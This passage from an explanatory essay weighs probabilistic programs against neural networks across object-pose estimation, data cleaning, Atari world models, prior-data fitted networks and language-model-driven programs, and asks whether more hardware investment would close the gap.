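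In this test 3DP3 took its starting guesses from DenseFusion, so it was correcting the network and could not have replaced it. A separate test used 2,000 synthetic images of difficult scenes, such as one object partly hidden behind another. The program started without DenseFusion's help and still beat it on most scenes and objects, but was about 20 times slower. The 3DP3 paper also notes that its model allows two objects to occupy the same space and ignores whether a stack would fall over. Anyone who reads the model can find such gaps without the testing needed to discover DenseFusion's mistakes.

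*Bayes3D* (2023) suggests that probabilistic programs need not be slow. The system searches for an object's position coarsely, then finely, and learns new objects in real time from a handful of views, without a neural network. The paper argues that neural systems need much more training data, struggle with heavily hidden objects and fail to report coherent uncertainty about a scene. These criticisms concern scenes of separate solid objects. A crowded street, with its reflections, leaves and clothing, would be much harder to render from an explicit model.

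### Cleaning data

Suppose a hospital database contains both "Boston" and "Bostn". PClean, a probabilistic programming language for correcting such errors, lets a user describe what a correct database would look like and how errors get into it, and then infers the correct entries. *PClean* (Lew, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) reports that programs of under 50 lines matched the leading data-cleaning systems of the time in accuracy and speed, and could handle millions of records. General-purpose probabilistic programming software was slower and less accurate on the same problems. PClean's advantage over specialist systems was therefore its short, adaptable programs more than its accuracy or speed.

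*TabClean* (2026), a newer competitor to PClean, also uses code, in this case reusable cleaning programs written by a language model. These programs had the best F1 score on five of six benchmark tables, including 0.99 out of 1 on a large table of tax records, where two rivals scored 0.02 or less. (F1 combines the share of corrections that were right with the share of errors found.) There seems to be no published comparison with PClean, so it is unclear which approach is better. But a team that wants readable cleaning rules may no longer need a probabilistic model.

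The same tests show how a system can fail before inference begins. HoloClean, an older system, picks each correction from a list of candidates. It did well on hospital records, where the list included the right value for 98.8% of the errors. For flight records the list never included the right value, so HoloClean could not have found it however it weighed the candidates.

### Learning the rules of a game

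To act in an unfamiliar place, an AI agent has to learn a world model from experience. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this for two Atari video games. From less than a minute of play, a language model writes hundreds of small Python programs that might explain what happened. One might encode the rule that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left. The researchers found that language models were better at writing ordinary Python than probabilistic programs, so their system adds noise to each program's prediction to turn it into a distribution.

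It then combines the programs' opinions by multiplication:

p(next state) ∝ ∏ pᵢ(next state)^wᵢ

The weight wᵢ, which the system fits to the recorded play, sets how much program i counts. In an invented example, a player is next to a wall. A program about the controls gives "moves left" a probability of 0.9 and has a weight of 1. A program about walls gives it 0.2 and has a weight of 2. Raising each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 for moving and 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 for staying, so the combined probability of moving is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.064) = 0.36. A reader can understand either program in seconds, but needs the weights and every other relevant program to predict what the model will do. The complete models are more than 4,000 lines long.

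A planning algorithm used the learned models to play. The neural rival, PPO, is a standard method that learns by trial and error:

| Player | Pong | Pong with three balls | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World, up to 3,000 steps of practice | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

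Pong scores are the margin in a game to 21, so PoE-World lost by about 21 to 9. It scored higher than PPO when practice was limited, but PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the player collected the first key. PPO never collected it, although neural agents designed for exploration have scored thousands of points after billions of frames.

PoE-World also received help that PPO did not. A separate detector gives it a list of objects with their positions and speeds, so it never processes pixels. The detector was unreliable, so the researchers repaired it by hand for both games. They say this made it infeasible to test the full Atari collection. The learned rules are readable partly because people had already chosen the object categories, such as skulls, ladders and the player.

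### Checking the claims about results and code

ProbComp claims that since 2019 its open-source platforms have produced results that "outperform machine learning in multiple application domains". It also claims that they need about a twentieth as many lines as expert handwritten code and run at least as fast. It cites no papers for either claim, but 3DP3 and PClean came from the MIT group behind the project.

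3DP3 partly supports the first claim. It beat two neural networks at estimating where objects are, but in the test on real images it took its starting guesses from one of them. PClean claimed only to match the best systems. NET-VISA, from a different group, beat a system that used no machine learning.

The claim about code compares two ways of writing a program. It doesn't cover neural networks, which can also take very little code. *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* includes a complete classifier for handwritten digits in 29 lines of Edward, a library for combining neural networks with probabilistic models. Those lines create 814,090 weights. A short program is easier to read only if it contains most of the information the system uses.

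None of these programs is designed to handle as many kinds of task as a leading neural model. As of late 2026, a single such model can hold a conversation, write software and prove new mathematical theorems. NET-VISA locates seismic events, and cleaning a database would require a new program. The systems closest to general use have a language model write a new probabilistic program for each question, so their breadth comes from the language model. For open-ended work in 2026, the practical choice is therefore between a neural network alone and a neural network combined with a probabilistic program.

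### Neural networks inside the model

Pyro and Edward let a programmer put a neural network wherever an ordinary function could go. This program describes small images of handwritten digits:

```
z = sample(four independent standard normals)
pixel_chances = network(z)
observe(coin_flips(pixel_chances), image)
```

Training adjusts the network until images drawn this way resemble real ones. A second network learns the reverse step, estimating `z` from an image. Together, the two networks are called a variational autoencoder.

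The text shows that the four numbers in `z` determine how likely each pixel is to be dark, but not what those numbers mean. One might control slant and another thickness, or each might affect both, and a researcher would have to vary them and look at the results. *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* concludes that a network's parameters are "just as opaque with as without probabilistic programming". The paper dates from 2018, when both libraries were new, but better software wouldn't give `z` a meaning.

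The 29-line classifier uses a different combination, in which every weight has a prior and the software infers a posterior for it. The software can then draw many complete networks and let them vote on each image. If they disagree, the user knows to be careful. But an expert on handwriting would have no way to dispute a statement like "this weight is probably between −1 and 1", because it isn't about handwriting.

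A network does less harm to transparency when it only suggests answers. DenseFusion's estimate gives 3DP3 a place to start, but the explicit model scores every arrangement of objects and can reject the estimate. A bad estimate might still lead the search to the wrong part of the scene. A user could see that the rendered image didn't match the photograph, but not why the network produced that estimate.

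### Networks that learn to do the inference

Another approach keeps the program and replaces the inference algorithm. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that "prior-data fitted networks" will take over most Bayesian prediction. To build one for the poll program, an engineer would:

1. Run the program forwards to get a vote share and 101 simulated answers.
2. Hide one answer and show the network the other 100.
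3. Adjust the network's weights to raise the probability it gave to the hidden answer.
4. Repeat with millions of simulated polls.

Training minimizes the average of −log q(hidden answer | other answers), where q is the network's predicted probability. No prediction has a lower expected value than the one given by Bayes' rule, so a large enough network approaches that prediction with enough training. Given the real poll, the network should predict a 52/102 chance, or about 0.51, that the next respondent names the leader, and it can do this in one pass, without sampling. Müller and colleagues report that such networks were over 200 times faster than earlier methods on small problems. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, the best known of these networks, TabPFN, predicted better in 5 seconds than competing methods did after 4 hours of tuning.

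The approach also allows richer models, because the engineer only needs a program that can produce artificial data, while Stan has to calculate the density of every trace. The assumptions stay in the engineer's program, where people can read them.

The network's output leaves out the latent variable, which here is the true vote share. The campaign wanted the chance that this share exceeds one half, which is 0.58, but the network's 0.51 is a different quantity. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these networks "hide the latent from the user". An engineer could train the network to predict the winner instead, but would have to anticipate that question. Related methods train a network to return a posterior for the latent variables themselves, which keeps the named variables that a user would want to discuss.

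A skeptic could check the poll's network against the exact answer but has no such check for TabPFN. TabPFN learned from artificial tables generated by random networks of causes, and its developers consider it unthinkable to compute that model's posterior by traditional methods. The prior is also so general that it contains no assumptions specific to the user's subject, so a doctor who disagreed with TabPFN's prediction for a patient would have no line about flu to change.

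### Language models as random draws

A program can also treat a language model as a distribution over text. A "sample" instruction draws a response from the model, and another instruction scores it. In Staton's example of sequential Monte Carlo steering, the score enforced a limit on word length. Anyone can check that rule, but the language model still determines which permitted sentence is most likely.

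Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026), in *PPDL*, turn this into a language for tasks with several steps. One example asks for a function that gives the nth centered hexagonal number, and mentions that the tenth is 271. In readable pseudocode:

```
plan = sample(language_model("Plan a solution"))
factor(judge("This plan is correct", plan))
code = sample(language_model("Write the code", plan))
factor(style_checker(code))
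return code
```

The judge is a language model too. The score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "true" rather than "false". Five runs produced three different formulas:

| Formula | Runs | Probability after scoring | Value for n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3n(n + 1) | 3 | 0.00005 | 331 |
| 1 + 3n(n − 1) | 1 | 0.99988 | 271 |
| 1 + 6n(n + 1)/2 | 1 | 0.00007 | 331 |

Choosing by score gave the right formula, where a majority vote would have given a wrong one. The user can also switch from voting to importance sampling or sequential Monte Carlo without rewriting the task.

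But 0.99988 depends on the language model's rating of a plan and on a tool that checks code for errors and warnings. Neither tested the function on the number 10, so 0.99988 is not the probability that the formula is correct. If the model had rated a bad plan far above the others, the program would have given a wrong formula an equally high probability. The programming language also allows hard rules that give a failed run a probability of zero. A rule requiring the function to return 271 would have removed both wrong formulas for a reason anyone could verify.

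In *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026) generate several versions of a program from a single language model response. They asked a model for a function that adds the smallest positive even number and the smallest prime, and it wrote `return 0 + 2`. While writing the 0, the model had also given some probability to other digits. Their method keeps those probabilities, treats the digit as a random variable and draws new versions of the program, one of which could be the correct `2 + 2`. Drawing these versions takes almost no extra computation and raised accuracy by up to 7% on tests of code and mathematics, though a separate check has to pick out the correct version.

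The method assumes that changing a digit would not have changed the model's later output. That is reasonable for a short sum, but less so if a later line depends on the digit. The resulting program shows which digits the language model considered, but not why the model treated 0 as a positive number.

### Would more investment close the gap?

Supporters of probabilistic programming can reasonably say that the comparison has been unfair, because companies have spent years adapting chips and software to neural networks. ProbComp argues that existing deep-learning systems are poorly suited to sequential Monte Carlo and to learning a model's structure. It also says that experimental chips from MIT could use 100 to 10,000 times less power on probabilistic programs. *A Hardware-oriented Approach for Efficient Bayesian Inference Computation and Deployment* (2026) describes the literature on specialized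 hardware for probabilistic inference as small but growing. Its approach is to choose algorithms that suit ordinary graphics chips, for models in which every unknown has a limited number of values.

Müller and colleagues agree that investment matters but draw the opposite conclusion. They expect computing power for training neural networks to keep growing faster than power for specialized inference, because the industry concentrates on training. They therefore favor training networks to do the inference.

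The opposing argument is that nobody knows what program to write. Da Costa discusses experiments in which agents learned simplified Atari games by weighing possible programs for the rules. They learned roughly as efficiently as people. But the candidates were all the programs up to a certain length in the same small language that defined the games, so the true rules were sure to be among them, whereas a modeler working outside a game has no such list.

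Searching for programs also takes a lot of computing power. If each step of a program can be any of 20 instructions, there are about 10 trillion ten-step programs, and each further step multiplies the number by 20. Hardware 10,000 times as efficient would let an exhaustive search reach programs only about three steps longer. Better search methods help far more, and the most successful one so far is to have a language model suggest the programs.

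The history of image recognition also counts against investment as the main explanation. Before 2012, researchers designed the features a system looked for by hand. The neural network that won that year's ImageNet contest learned its own features and ran on two graphics cards made for video games, and most of the investment came afterwards. A supporter of probabilistic programs could answer that neural networks benefited from luck, because the games industry had already paid for chips that suited them.

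Investment could plausibly make inference much faster for models people already know how to write, such as those for earthquakes or objects on a table. It is less clear how investment would supply the missing models of faces, fabrics or everyday common sense. Language models can now write down some of that knowledge, but they are neural networks, and what they write can include errors they have learned. A fairer test would give a probabilistic system and a neural network the same computing budget and the same raw pixels, with no ready-made object detector. If the probabilistic system could learn to play Montezuma's Revenge under those conditions, the case for investing in it would be much stronger.
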